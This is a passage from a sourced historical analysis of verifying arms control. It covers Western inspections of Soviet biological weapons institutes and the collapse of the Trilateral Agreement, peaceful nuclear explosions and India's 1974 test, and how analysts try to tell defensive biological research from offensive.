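| Institute | What the visitors found | What their hosts said or did |
|---|---|---|
| Microbiology, Obolensk | Aerosol test chambers, one of them built for explosions, and plague laboratories | Closed parts of the building, citing quarantine, and resisted a close look at the explosive chamber |
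| Molecular biology, Koltsovo | Research on smallpox and related viruses, and an aerosol chamber that could be used with explosives | Technical staff admitted the smallpox research; senior officials then contradicted them |
| Ultrapure preparations, Leningrad | Aerosol and explosive chambers, enclosed milling machines and work on plague | The chambers were for agricultural projects and the mills were for grinding salt |

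Most of this equipment has lawful uses. A laboratory can use an aerosol chamber to test a vaccine against an inhaled disease or to test a weapon, and the chamber may look the same either way. To tell how a chamber had been used, the visitors needed records of past experiments, samples and frank conversations with the staff. But they could not work through documents, they had to argue over sampling, and the conversations were stilted. They also had too little time to pursue the most important questions.

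Some of the explanations were hard to believe. Agricultural research rarely needs an explosion-resistant chamber, and the Koltsovo officials could not properly explain why they had smallpox at all. But the hosts did not need to convince anybody as long as they withheld any document or sample that would have contradicted them. Afterwards, the Soviet government continued to deny the violation.

The visits confirmed a good deal for the two Western governments. The equipment was where Pasechnik had led them to expect it, and Kelly thought this justified trusting him about places they had not seen. The test was not fully independent, because the team had used Pasechnik's information to choose the sites and to interpret what it found there. Kelly warns that other intelligence can colour an inspector's technical judgement. Alibek, who had helped host the visits, provided stronger confirmation after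 he defected in the autumn of 1992. He told the Americans that the Soviet side had used deception before and during the visits.

### Soviet visitors in the United States

Gorbachev's invitation had no conditions at first, but by late 1990 Soviet negotiators expected return visits. In December 1991 a Soviet team visited four American sites. Three were military sites that had contributed to the U.S. offensive program before 1969, and the fourth was a contractor that supplied vaccines to the armed forces.

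At Pine Bluff in Arkansas the Soviet team saw decaying storage bunkers, fermenters and derelict lines for filling weapons. At Fort Detrick in Maryland they saw partly dismantled test chambers. The test grids at Dugway in Utah still worked, because the Americans had used them for defensive work around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The team concluded that the United States had kept a weapons capability in storage.

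Kelly dismisses this as an obvious attempt to match the Western charges, and he is probably right. Still, the visit showed how hard it is for a country to prove through a site visit that it has ended a weapons program, because old equipment can look like reserve capacity and defensive work can look like weapons testing.

### Yeltsin's admission and Alibek's evidence

Boris Yeltsin ended the official denials in 1992. On 11 April he issued a decree declaring programs that violated the convention illegal, and he acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run one. The CISSM slides attribute his public disclosure to American pressure, and Kelly thinks the visits also encouraged it. The admission came more than two years after Pasechnik's evidence and needed a change of government.

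Yeltsin did not, or could not, make the officials who had run the program account for it. He had promised to dismiss General Anatoly Kuntsevich and three other senior figures, but he dismissed none of them, and Kuntsevich headed the new commission meant to oversee compliance. Yeltsin also complained that his deputies could not get information. Russia's first declaration to the United Nations about its past program was so incomplete that the CISSM slides call it a "débâcle".

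Yeltsin had admitted the program's existence months before Alibek defected. But as Biopreparat's deputy chief, Alibek knew far more about the organisation than Pasechnik, who had run one institute. His long debriefing supplied much of what outsiders know about the program's scale. He also reported that Russia was continuing parts of the program, which mattered more to the governments then negotiating with Yeltsin.

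### The Trilateral Agreement

Another defector from Pasechnik's old institute had already raised that suspicion. The British foreign secretary and the American deputy secretary of state protested to the Russian government in August 1992, and officials of the three countries met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September. Their joint statement became known as the Trilateral Agreement.

In the text published in the State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), Russia said it had ended offensive research, dismantled its experimental production lines, closed its test site, halved the staff of its military biological programs and cut their research funding by 30 percent. It agreed to visits to "any non-military biological site at any time", with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews and recording, subject to protection for commercial secrets. Comparable visits to American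 and British sites would follow.

The governments agreed only to create working groups that would discuss visits to military sites "on a reciprocal basis", though the CISSM slides describe the statement as a promise of access to them. The defence ministry held the weapons, so this left access to the most important sites to later talks.

The first test was an inquiry that Yeltsin had ordered at the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations. A commission of senior Russian academics met there from 18 to 21 November 1992 with American and British observers. According to Kelly, the observers asked the questions while the commission watched. The commission found nothing improper in the institute's current work. The observers left frustrated by both the inquiry and the institute's continuing work.

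American and British teams then visited Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, and Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. They had to give 24 hours' notice, and often gave it on a Friday for a Monday visit. A separate agreement in May 1993 had limited recording and sampling. It also introduced managed access, under which a host may protect its secrets by restricting what inspectors see.

The definition of a site caused more trouble, because the Russians treated each legal entity as a separate site. Berdsk and Omutninsk each shared their grounds with other suspect organisations, and the teams could inspect those only by giving up a visit somewhere else.

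Even so, the visits to Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk produced some of the best physical evidence. The teams found large production halls in hardened buildings, aerosol chambers, space for weapons-filling lines and much stricter biological containment than the current work needed. A vaccine factory has little reason to put its fermenters in a building designed to survive an attack. Kelly took these findings as evidence of what the plants had done since 1975. They did not show what Russia was doing in 1994, and he concedes that no visit produced a "smoking gun".

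British ministers later gave Parliament different counts of these visits. Hansard (1994) records Douglas Hogg's answer that experts had visited five non-military sites, in November 1992, September 1993 and January 1994. In 1999, according to Hansard, Tony Lloyd counted four facilities, with visits from 5 to 16 October 1993 and from 10 to 21 January 1994. The fifth site must be the institute in St Petersburg (formerly Leningrad), since Hogg counted the November 1992 inquiry as a visit and Lloyd did not. Kelly's dates agree with Lloyd's, so the "September 1993" in Hogg's answer was probably a mistake.

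### Why the visits stopped

Russian teams made their return visits in February and March 1994. They chose a government animal disease centre off New York, Evans Medical in Liverpool, and two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer. One Pfizer site, at Vigo in Indiana, had been an anthrax plant in the Second World War, and what remained there clearly dated from the 1940s. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in. Kelly believes the industry's anger contributed to the United States rejecting the convention's draft inspection protocol in 2001.

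The Liverpool visit went better. The Russians suspected Evans Medical of making anthrax, but it had packaged anthrax vaccine, made elsewhere, for British troops in the Gulf War. Its managers, accompanied by government advisers, gave the Russians the access they asked for and, in Kelly's judgement, showed that the company had never done prohibited work. Kelly was a British official and may not have been impartial, but the case suggests that a lawful defensive supplier can answer a suspicion if it has little to hide and is willing to let inspectors in.

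Talks about military sites began in London in April 1994. The Russian negotiators wanted "rules of the road" before any visits, including a two-day limit, a narrow definition of each site and objectives that both sides had approved. The Americans and British gave confidential accounts of their own old offensive programs. Russia gave nothing in return until October, when it made a presentation that Kelly found well short of what the Americans and British had expected.

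Russia also asked to see American military medical laboratories in other countries, but the three governments never found a way to arrange visits outside their own territories. According to the CISSM slides, the Russian defence ministry and the Military-Industrial Commission used this demand and the dispute over rules to end the process, reversing concessions that Russian diplomats had made.

Reciprocity made such tactics easier. The United States and Britain wanted something close to a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site at another treaty member's request. Because a challenge inspection is a response to a particular suspicion, the accused country gets no automatic right to inspect the accuser. Once each visit gave Russia the right to a return visit, it could turn attention to Western laboratories. But Kelly thinks the process might not have continued without return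 visits, because Russian institute directors would have found it harder to accept foreigners in their buildings.

The Western governments also lost interest, because they had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, who did not reply. No American or British team had entered a Russian military biological site under the agreement. By 2002, according to Kelly, Western experts disagreed about whether the Russian program was active, dormant or beyond revival.

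### Russia's position and the current American charge

In its annual compliance report, the State Department (2025) now concludes that Russia has an offensive biological weapons program, in violation of the convention, and that it "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia still officially maintains that the Soviet work was purely defensive, which Zilinskas calls a lie.

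The American report's published evidence mostly concerns secrecy and construction. Russia has never declared its military biological sites in its annual returns to the United Nations, and it has criminalized disclosing information about the Soviet program. In 2024 it continued a costly renovation of the defence ministry's virus institute at Sergiyev Posad, formerly Zagorsk. All of this fits an offensive program, but a government with a secretive defensive program might also renovate a virus institute and keep foreigners out. The public evidence alone therefore does not prove the charge, though the intelligence behind it may be stronger. The two governments held no talks about the matter in 2024.

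Outsiders still struggle to learn even about accidents. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery* reported that a 28-year-old researcher at the anti-plague institute in Irkutsk had died of an unidentified infection. Officials ruled out pneumonic plague and denied that safety procedures had failed, but nearly two weeks later they had not named the cause. The article contains no evidence of weapons work.

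In June 2026 Russia's defence ministry also renewed the country's 2022 accusation about laboratories in Ukraine, saying that newly declassified American papers supported it, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The ministry pointed to a map of laboratories whose studies involved the pathogens that cause plague, anthrax, Ebola and other diseases. Public health laboratories study the same pathogens, so the map does not establish a violation.

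## Peaceful nuclear explosions: when the permitted and the forbidden device are the same

The teams that visited Soviet institutes could at least hope to find a document or sample that showed what a test chamber was for. A peaceful nuclear explosion, one said to serve a civilian purpose such as excavation or gas extraction, is harder to inspect. Even if inspectors watched engineers lower the device into its shaft and were satisfied that the engineers really meant to dig a canal, the explosion would still be a bomb test.

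According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of civilian nuclear explosives and that of nuclear weapons. Both release their energy through a very fast nuclear reaction, and the same device produces the same energy under a hillside as over a city. Engineers might want a civilian device to fit down a drill hole or produce less fallout, while an air force wants one that an aircraft can carry, but these differences don't make the civilian device harmless. A successful test also shows a government that its design works, whatever reason it gives for testing.

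The purpose test in the Biological Weapons Convention therefore works badly for nuclear explosives. A large stock of anthrax is evidence of a weapons program, but the number of nuclear explosives is weak evidence of their purpose, because one is enough for a weapon and a peaceful canal project might need dozens.

### What Article V promised

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 handled the problem by banning the device and offering its benefits as a service. Under the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them "or other nuclear explosive devices". That phrase includes devices meant for peaceful uses such as mining. The treaty uses similar wording to define the nuclear powers as countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967.

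In return, Article V offered the other members the "potential benefits from any peaceful applications of nuclear explosions", without discrimination and under international observation. The price of the explosives would be as low as possible and would exclude the cost of research and development. A country that wanted to blast a harbour could arrange it through an international body or directly with a nuclear power. The nuclear power would supply and fire the device without teaching the customer how to build a bomb.

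The article was a compromise. Weiss (2010) recounts in *India and the NPT* that some countries without nuclear weapons, including India, wanted the treaty to explicitly allow peaceful explosions. India treated them as part of unrestricted access to peaceful nuclear energy, according to *NPT@50*, published by IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi. But letting each country carry out its own explosions would have defeated the treaty's main purpose, so the negotiators left the explosions to the nuclear powers.

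This was more careful than the exemption for biological defence, which lets every member do its own protective research. But it made most of the world depend on a few countries for a technology that those countries called peaceful when they used it themselves. No country ever asked for the service, according to Weiss, and the civilian explosion programs help to explain why.

### The American and Soviet programs

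The American program, Plowshare, began in 1957 and carried out 27 explosions between 1961 and 1973. The best known, Sedan, blew a crater almost 400 metres wide in the Nevada desert in 1962 and spread fallout far beyond the test site. Planners hoped to excavate a harbour in Alaska and a new canal across Central America, but they built neither. Engineers used three later tests in New Mexico and Colorado to free natural gas from dense rock. They got some, but it was slightly radioactive and nobody sold it to the public. The government ended the program in 1977.

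The Soviet program was much larger, with about 120 explosions between 1965 and 1988. Geologists recorded the shock waves from many of them to map deep rock. Engineers used others to make storage cavities, raise the output of oil and gas fields, and create a reservoir in Kazakhstan. In 1966 they used one to seal a gas well in Uzbekistan that had been burning for nearly three years. Some projects succeeded, but several left contamination behind. Weiss reports that the United States and Russia each eventually concluded that nuclear explosions had no advantage over conventional ones for civilian work.

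Some supporters also had a military reason to keep the programs going. Edward Teller, a physicist who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, was Plowshare's leading advocate. IDSA's *Why underground nuclear tests can no longer be peaceful* cites his biographer Peter Goodchild, who argues that Teller feared a test ban and used the economic case for peaceful explosions to continue nuclear testing. Both superpowers already had the bomb, but a country without it could use a civilian program to take the remaining step toward acquiring it.

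### India's promises to its suppliers

India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it was not bound by the treaty's ban on explosive devices and had no claim to the service offered in Article V. It relied instead on the idea that a nuclear explosion could be peaceful, an idea both superpowers had made respectable. The only legal limits on its plutonium came from its suppliers.

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, as foreign aid. The United States sold India the heavy water that the reactor needed to sustain its chain reaction. CIRUS produced plutonium, and from 1964 India could separate it from the spent fuel at its own plant. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified documents, describes the safeguards on both the reactor and the heavy water as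 weak.

The terms come from three documents: *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), a summary of the reactor agreement; an account of a Canadian–Indian letter about fuel, also published by the National Security Archive; and a U.S. Department of State (1970) telegram quoting the heavy-water contract.

| Supply | What India promised | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor from Canada, 1956 | To use it for peaceful purposes only | Minimal safeguards |
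| Fuel from Canada | To use the fuel, and any plutonium made with it, only for peaceful purposes | India kept the records and inspected itself; Canada could ask for a joint audit |
| Heavy water from the United States, contract of March 1960 | To use it for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes" | No safeguards |

None of these promises mentioned explosions. The fuel letter's promise about plutonium covered only plutonium made with Canadian material, and the 1956 agreement let India supply its own fuel. Self-inspection was also a poor guard against diversion. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a cable sent on the day of the test, relayed a 1972 opinion from Canada's nuclear regulator that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and write it off as scrap or processing losses.

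### Two readings of "peaceful"

India held that a peaceful explosive was not a weapon, so it could make one without breaking its promises. According to the National Security Archive, India insisted in its dealings with Canada that it was free to use nuclear technology "for any peaceful purposes", including explosives.

The American government disagreed, and told India so well before the test. In its telegram of September 1970, the State Department called developing such explosives "tantamount" to developing nuclear weapons and said the United States would not accept the use of CIRUS plutonium in any explosive, for any purpose, as peaceful research. American officials gave India's Atomic Energy Commission a formal note with the same message on 16 November 1970. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device.

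India had a case based on the wording alone. The reactor agreement predated Plowshare, so its drafters may never have thought about explosions. The omission in the heavy-water contract is harder for the American side to explain, because by March 1960 the United States had been planning peaceful explosions for three years and its officials could have excluded them in a sentence. A warning ten years later did not change the text, but it meant India could not claim to have misunderstood what its suppliers wanted.

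Sarkar (2012), in *India's Nuclear Limbo as a Normative Challenge to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, finds the American position paradoxical because it treated nuclear explosives as peaceful only in some countries' hands. The charge of unequal treatment is fair, but the American reasoning about the device itself was consistent, because an Indian test would give the bomb to a new country, whereas American and Soviet tests did not.

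### The test of 18 May 1974

Indian scientists had considered a peaceful explosion for almost a decade. After China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear program, argued publicly for a deterrent. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed nuclear weapons but, by Weiss's account, gave in when Bhabha offered him a "compromise", the pursuit of a peaceful nuclear explosive. If Weiss is right, the peaceful project began as the part of a weapons proposal that Shastri would accept.

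*Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar, 2022) quotes a CIA estimate from October 1965 that India might test a nuclear device underground and claim to be exploring peaceful uses. In 1966, a British government panel under Lord Chalfont reached the same conclusion. It thought an underground test would be easier to disguise as peaceful and would let India avoid a charge of breaking its agreement with Canada. The panel put the cost at about £1 million.

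Even so, the test surprised Washington. In January 1972 State Department analysts had warned that India could probably hide its preparations, because American intelligence gave the subject little priority. In August 1972 a U.S. intelligence estimate put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even". A later official review criticized the estimate for its "waffling judgments".

India exploded the device under the Rajasthan desert at Pokhran. Two hours later, according to Sarkar, Foreign Secretary Kewal Singh told the American chargé d'affaires, David Schneider, that India needed to keep up with a technology useful for mining and earth moving, and that it still opposed any military use of nuclear energy. Schneider replied that his government did not think anyone could distinguish a peaceful explosion from a military one. In January 1975 two of the scientists responsible, Raja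 Ramanna and R. Chidambaram, presented the test to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a 12-kiloton experiment on industrial uses.

The test broke no treaty. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which India had joined, allowed underground explosions, and India was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sarkar also cites Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in India's defence, but this is weaker support than the other two points. The article shows that governments accepted the idea of a peaceful explosion, but it promised the benefits of such explosions only to members and did not let countries without nuclear weapons build the device.

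American officials disagreed about whether the test had broken the supply contracts. On the day of the test, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Rush cabled that the United States considered it a violation of the heavy-water terms. Yet *The Legacy of India's Nuclear Weapons Test* (Hafeez, 2024) reports that the Nixon administration officially held that India had violated no agreement, and that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger silenced talk of sanctions. A promise of "peaceful" use gives weak protection if the supplier would rather not enforce its own interpretation of the word.

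Ramanna, who had led the team, dropped the peaceful description in 1997, saying that "a bomb is a bomb" and "the test was not all that peaceful". He said this 23 years after the test, when India's supporters of nuclear weapons were pressing for new ones, and one scientist's view does not settle what Prime Minister Indira Gandhi intended. But the lack of any civilian follow-up also suggests that the test was not entirely peaceful. Hafeez, a critic of Indian policy who works at a research institute in Islamabad, notes that India has never tried to use a nuclear explosive for mining, canals or anything similar.

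### Twenty-four years between tests

India did not test again until May 1998, when it exploded five devices and declared itself a nuclear weapons state. For the 24 years in between, it had a proven design, its own plutonium and the people who had made the first device.

Even before India's first test, estimates of the time it needed to build a bomb were short. In 1960 Bhabha told Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru that he could make one in about a year. The American estimate of August 1972 was that India could produce a device within a few days to a year of deciding to. Ten days after the test, a NATO assessment based on British analysis concluded that India could have a usable weapon in six to twelve months. India had no treaty obligation to break, but if it had, these figures would have been estimates of its breakout time.

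Sarkar reads the long delay as restraint. She argues that American policy rested on "nuclear fatalism", the belief that any country able to build nuclear weapons will build them. India showed this ability with its 1974 test but, by her account, took no steps towards an arsenal until at least 1983, when it started its guided missile program. She dates the decision to build weapons to about 1988–89. Between the test and that decision, India had several reasons to go further, including tense relations with its neighbours and with the United States, but it kept campaigning for disarmament.

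The weapons laboratories' record fits this account less well. Weiss reports that scientists made the plutonium core for at least one of the 1998 devices in 1981, well within Sarkar's period of inaction. The Carter administration had also received intelligence that India was preparing another test. Later governments planned tests in December 1995 and May 1996. According to Hafeez, they dropped the plans only after American satellites spotted the preparations and diplomats applied pressure.

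Sarkar argues persuasively that the 1974 test did not lead automatically to deployed weapons. A single core falls short of an arsenal, and a government can keep the option of building one without having decided to do so. But while India held back from building weapons, it seems to have kept improving its ability to build them. After about 1989, "latent" may no longer be the right word, because by then India was probably assembling unannounced weapons.

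Other countries had to plan for India's capability. When Indira Gandhi assured Pakistan that the test was peaceful, Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto answered that it was a question "not only of intentions but of capabilities", as Pakistan's Dawn newspaper reported in June 1974. Bhutto had decided in early 1972 to pursue a weapons program, so the Indian test did not start it. Hafeez thinks Pakistan would have pursued the bomb with less zeal without the test, which is plausible but impossible to check.

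### South Africa, Argentina and Brazil

South Africa's weapons program also began, at least officially, as research on peaceful explosions. The minister of mines approved the research in 1971, and the country's mining industry was the obvious customer. By 1974 Prime Minister John Vorster had authorized work on a device and a test site in the Kalahari Desert. A Soviet satellite detected the site in August 1977, and South Africa abandoned it under foreign pressure. The government then made the program's aim explicitly military in its secret plans. It built six bombs, which it dismantled before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

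Insiders disagree about when the purpose changed. Former nuclear officials have placed the change in 1977 or 1978. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that the decision to build a deterrent dated from 1974. The government destroyed many of the records along with the weapons, so the question may stay open. The change may have made little difference to the engineers, since much of the early work was the same for either purpose.

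The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco banned nuclear weapons from Latin America but allowed explosions for peaceful purposes, even with devices similar to those in weapons. It also defined a nuclear weapon partly by features that suit it to war. Argentina and Brazil concluded from this wording that they could develop peaceful nuclear explosives. The United States, Mexico and others replied that every known nuclear explosive had those features, so no device would qualify as peaceful until somebody invented one without them.

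Neither country exploded a device, though Brazil's military had dug a deep shaft at Cachimbo that looked suitable for a test. President Fernando Collor closed it in 1990. That year he and Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, renounced peaceful explosions, and in 1991 the two countries signed an agreement that banned them because nobody could distinguish the devices from weapons. They also set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear materials. The dispute ended when two new civilian governments stopped wanting the option, without any change to the treaty's wording.

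### Tighter terms for suppliers

India's test led the supplier countries to close the gap that India had used. In 1975 they began secret talks in London that produced the Nuclear Suppliers Group, initially seven countries. Dean Rust, an American arms control official at the time, said in an interview for ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomats, that the group's purpose was to set common rules so that buyers could not play one seller off against another. The group's 1978 guidelines require a buyer to rule out any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device, so nobody has to decide whether an explosion is peaceful.

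Suppliers also used their leverage to bring more countries under the treaty's ban on devices. In 1969 President Nixon had ordered officials not to pressure other governments over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five days after the Indian test, Kissinger commissioned a review of that policy. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney 2020) shows that Canada then made uranium for Italy and reactors for South Korea conditional on ratification, while the United States let Japan worry about its nuclear supplies. All three countries ratified within about two years. In Italy and Japan, the test had at first given opponents of the treaty an argument for keeping their countries' nuclear option.

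Export controls were less effective against India itself. Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India in 1976, but the Soviet Union supplied it instead. A 1978 American law required buyers to accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities, but other suppliers still sold to India without that condition until the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in the early 1990s. By then India had been able to make nuclear explosives for more than fifteen years. In 2008 the group exempted India from the rule, although India had tested weapons in the meantime and still had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

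### Yield limits and observers in the 1976 treaty

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Without a matching limit on civilian explosions, either could have fired a larger device away from its test site and claimed it was for excavation. Both had conducted many tests above that limit in the preceding decade, according to a fact sheet in the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*.

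The treaty they signed in May 1976 therefore set the same 150-kiloton limit for any single peaceful explosion. A group of explosions fired almost together, as in digging a canal, could total up to 1,500 kilotons, but if the total exceeded 150, the other side had to be able to identify and measure each explosion. FAS's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976) also bans any explosion that "does not carry out a peaceful application". In an accompanying statement, the two governments agreed that testing a new explosive did not count as a peaceful application, even if they meant the explosive for civilian use. Such tests had to take place at the declared weapons sites, under the rules for weapons tests.

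Under that statement, the superpowers could no longer use the argument India had made two years earlier, that its explosion was an experiment to learn about the technology. Between them, such an experiment now legally counted as a weapons test.

The original protocol, reproduced in FAS's *Protocol to the Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, required the country planning an explosion to report its purpose, place, date and size at least 90 days before putting the explosives in the ground. The country had to admit foreign observers if the total yield was above 150 kilotons, or if it was between 100 and 150 kilotons and both sides thought observers were needed to confirm it. The observers could examine rock samples, watch the host place each device and seal the hole, and check that the surrounding works matched the stated purpose. Host staff took photographs for them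 with instant cameras, and both sides received copies.

None of these rights covered the design of the explosive. Observers could confirm that a canal project looked like one, and instruments could confirm the yield, but nobody could confirm that the host had learned nothing useful for its weapons. The negotiators seem to have accepted this and focused on ensuring that a peaceful explosion offered no more benefit to a weapons program than a permitted weapons test would. Smaller explosions needed no observers, and one the size of India's would have required only the paperwork.

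The treaty did not take effect until 11 December 1990, with a revised protocol that provided for closer measurement of yields. The American program had ended thirteen years earlier, and the last Soviet peaceful explosion was in 1988, so these procedures were never used on an actual peaceful explosion.

### The test ban and China's request

Negotiators gave up trying to regulate peaceful nuclear explosions and banned them in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty's members promise not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion "or any other nuclear explosion". Under such a ban, monitors have to detect that an explosion happened and that it was nuclear, but they do not have to determine its purpose.

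During the negotiations, China asked for an exception for peaceful explosions, arguing that they might one day prove useful and that a treaty should not close off a technology for good. Almost every other delegation objected that any such explosion could yield military information. In June 1996 China accepted a compromise. Ten years after the treaty takes effect, a review conference must consider permitting peaceful explosions if any member asks. It can proceed only by consensus, and any amendment must exclude military benefits. Nobody has explained how an amendment could do that when the peaceful and military devices are the same.

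The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with India among the opponents. Nearly 180 countries have since ratified it, but in 2026 it is still not in force, because it requires ratification by all 44 countries that had significant nuclear facilities when it was negotiated. Nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. China's review could take place only ten years after the treaty enters into force, so that period has not begun.

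IDSA calls Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty a dead letter since the test ban. That is true politically, and in 2000 the treaty's members agreed to interpret Article V in light of the ban. But the article remains in the text, and the test ban has not yet entered into force. India has joined neither treaty, so it would not violate either one if it exploded another device underground and called it peaceful.

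## How to judge whether research is really defensive

Negotiators could ban all nuclear explosions because few countries expected to want peaceful ones. But a ban on all work with dangerous microbes would also end vaccine research, so governments still have to decide what a laboratory's work is for.

The diplomats who negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention gave a little guidance on what counts as defensive research. According to a paper in the files of the National Academy of Sciences (1989), the American negotiator James Leonard said on 28 September 1971 that research on treatments and protective equipment might need "laboratory quantities" of harmful agents. He ruled out keeping agents to deter an enemy. The Soviet delegate confirmed this reading the same day. KGB officers who later told scientists that the Soviet Union had to match an American program were therefore using a justification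 that both governments had rejected.

These statements did not explain how an outsider could tell one kind of research from the other. In a 1970 study for SIPRI, Milton Leitenberg, later a historian of the Soviet program, tried to find features that distinguished them. He recalls in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* that such distinctions were perhaps possible, but he admits that the reasoning was circular, because the verdict on any piece of research depended largely on what the analyst already knew or suspected about the country's whole program.

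### The London meeting of April 1989

On 1–3 April 1989, working groups from the American and Soviet academies of sciences met in London. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg led the Americans. Neither group spoke for its government, and both agreed not to publicise the discussion. The first agenda item was the line between permitted and unpermitted research.

Robert Chanock, a virologist at the US National Institutes of Health, argued that research is defensive unless it is accompanied by large stocks of organisms that can cause serious disease or by work on delivery systems. His test would allow a laboratory to grow weakened vaccine strains in bulk, because regulators require large batches for safety testing.

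Chanock also saw no defensive reason to store large volumes of live, virulent organisms for long, and he wanted a strict ban on doing so. Makers of some vaccines must grow large amounts of a dangerous organism before killing it, but they can kill it soon afterwards. He treated engineered organisms that produce toxins as a special case, because other countries could reasonably fear them even at the research stage. A government doing such work would have to declare it, justify it and accept inspections.

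An inspector can check for stocks, storage and delivery equipment without knowing anyone's motives. The Soviet program as a whole would have failed this test because it had production plants and machines for filling weapons. A single research institute could have passed if it improved an agent and left production to a factory elsewhere. Chanock partly covered this gap by requiring frequent public disclosure and challenge inspections at any time, but the convention requires neither. John Steinbruner, a political scientist in the American group, proposed numerical limits on stocks instead.

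No one in the Soviet group came from Biopreparat, but some members' institutions had ties to the weapons program or to the secret defence program, Problem 5. Vadim Ivanov, the group's chairman, directed the Shemyakin Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry, which Yuri Ovchinnikov had led until his death in 1988. Dmitry Lvov had succeeded Viktor Zhdanov as head of the Institute of Virology. Sergei Prozorovskiy directed the health ministry's Institute of Epidemiology and Microbiology, better known as the Gamaleya Institute, which housed the Problem 5 commission. Evgeniy Sverdlov directed the Institute of Molecular Genetics, and V. Abarenkov came from the Institute for USA and Canada Studies. K. Rayevskiy headed the infectious diseases department at the defence ministry's Research Institute for Military Medicine. The minutes don't show how much any of them knew about the weapons.

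Several of the Soviet proposals relied on openness. Rayevskiy wanted an international body to keep a register of laboratories' tasks, purposes, expected results and funding, as well as lists of controlled and permitted activities. Sverdlov objected that registering everything permitted would be impractical and could inhibit research. Prozorovskiy and Abarenkov suggested a joint commission of legislators, officials and scientists to review both countries' defence programs. Ivanov read out proposals from the Soviet diplomat Antonov, who wanted some patents declared inconsistent with the convention and wanted scientists to rule on which activities it allowed.

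The groups met again in Moscow on 6 October, the month in which Vladimir Pasechnik defected. According to minutes by the National Academy of Sciences (1989), Rayevskiy presented a list of allowed and forbidden work. He would have allowed studies of the structure and effects of biological weapons, and of how aerosols spread in test chambers. Two of his proposed bans were hard to reconcile. One covered making and testing the weapons "in quantities in excess of that needed for assessment of methods of defense", which implied that smaller quantities were acceptable. The other covered developing, making or testing the weapons and their means of delivery, without mentioning quantity. He would also have banned combat-ready stocks and special military units for biological warfare. The allowance for chamber studies would have given the Soviet hosts a lawful explanation for the aerosol chambers that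 foreign visitors found at Obolensk and Koltsovo fifteen months later. Lederberg thought the convention permitted all research, and that governments should calm suspicion by doing the work in public.

The next day the Americans visited Rayevskiy's institute in Leningrad. Its director, Major General Victor Vladimirov, said that it did no classified work and studied natural diseases that might infect soldiers. When Lederberg asked about defence against biological attack, Vladimirov replied that the same measures would serve both purposes and "kill two rabbits with one bullet". His answer was reasonable, but it shows that a stated purpose is little help in judging whether research is defensive.

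### Lists of warning signs

Intelligence agencies have tried to replace judgements about motive with checklists. Leitenberg reproduces a 1993 American list of about forty features that distinguish a weapons facility from a legitimate one. They include military funding, guard towers, the absence of commercial products, and equipment for filling munitions rather than bottles. He finds that it separates a weapons plant from a drug factory reasonably well.

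A defensive laboratory is harder to judge, because it too may have military funding, tight security, dangerous microbes and no products to sell. A similar Russian list from the same year includes secret research, high-containment laboratories and equipment for studying aerosols. Leitenberg notes that this list would have identified the Soviet program. It would also flag several American defence laboratories.

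A bacterium can have a trait that looks suspicious until its history is known, as a dispute in Germany showed. In June 2001 a campaign group called the Sunshine Project accused the German armed forces' medical laboratories of crossing into offensive work. Part of its evidence was a disease-causing bacterium with genes for antibiotic resistance, a trait that a weapons designer might want. The genes were already in the strain when the German laboratory obtained it from a Swedish defence laboratory, and biologists routinely use such genes as markers when they alter bacteria. The group later conceded that an aggressive intention could "surely be excluded".

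### Threat-assessment research and the American projects

In threat-assessment research, defenders build or test a feared weapon to learn how dangerous it is. Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001) disclosed three secret American projects of this kind in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, published in the New York Times on 4 September 2001. Almost everything outsiders know about the projects comes from these three journalists.

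| Project | Agency | What it did or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision, 1997–2000 | CIA | Built a model of a Soviet-designed bomblet and tested how it spread harmless stand-ins for germs |
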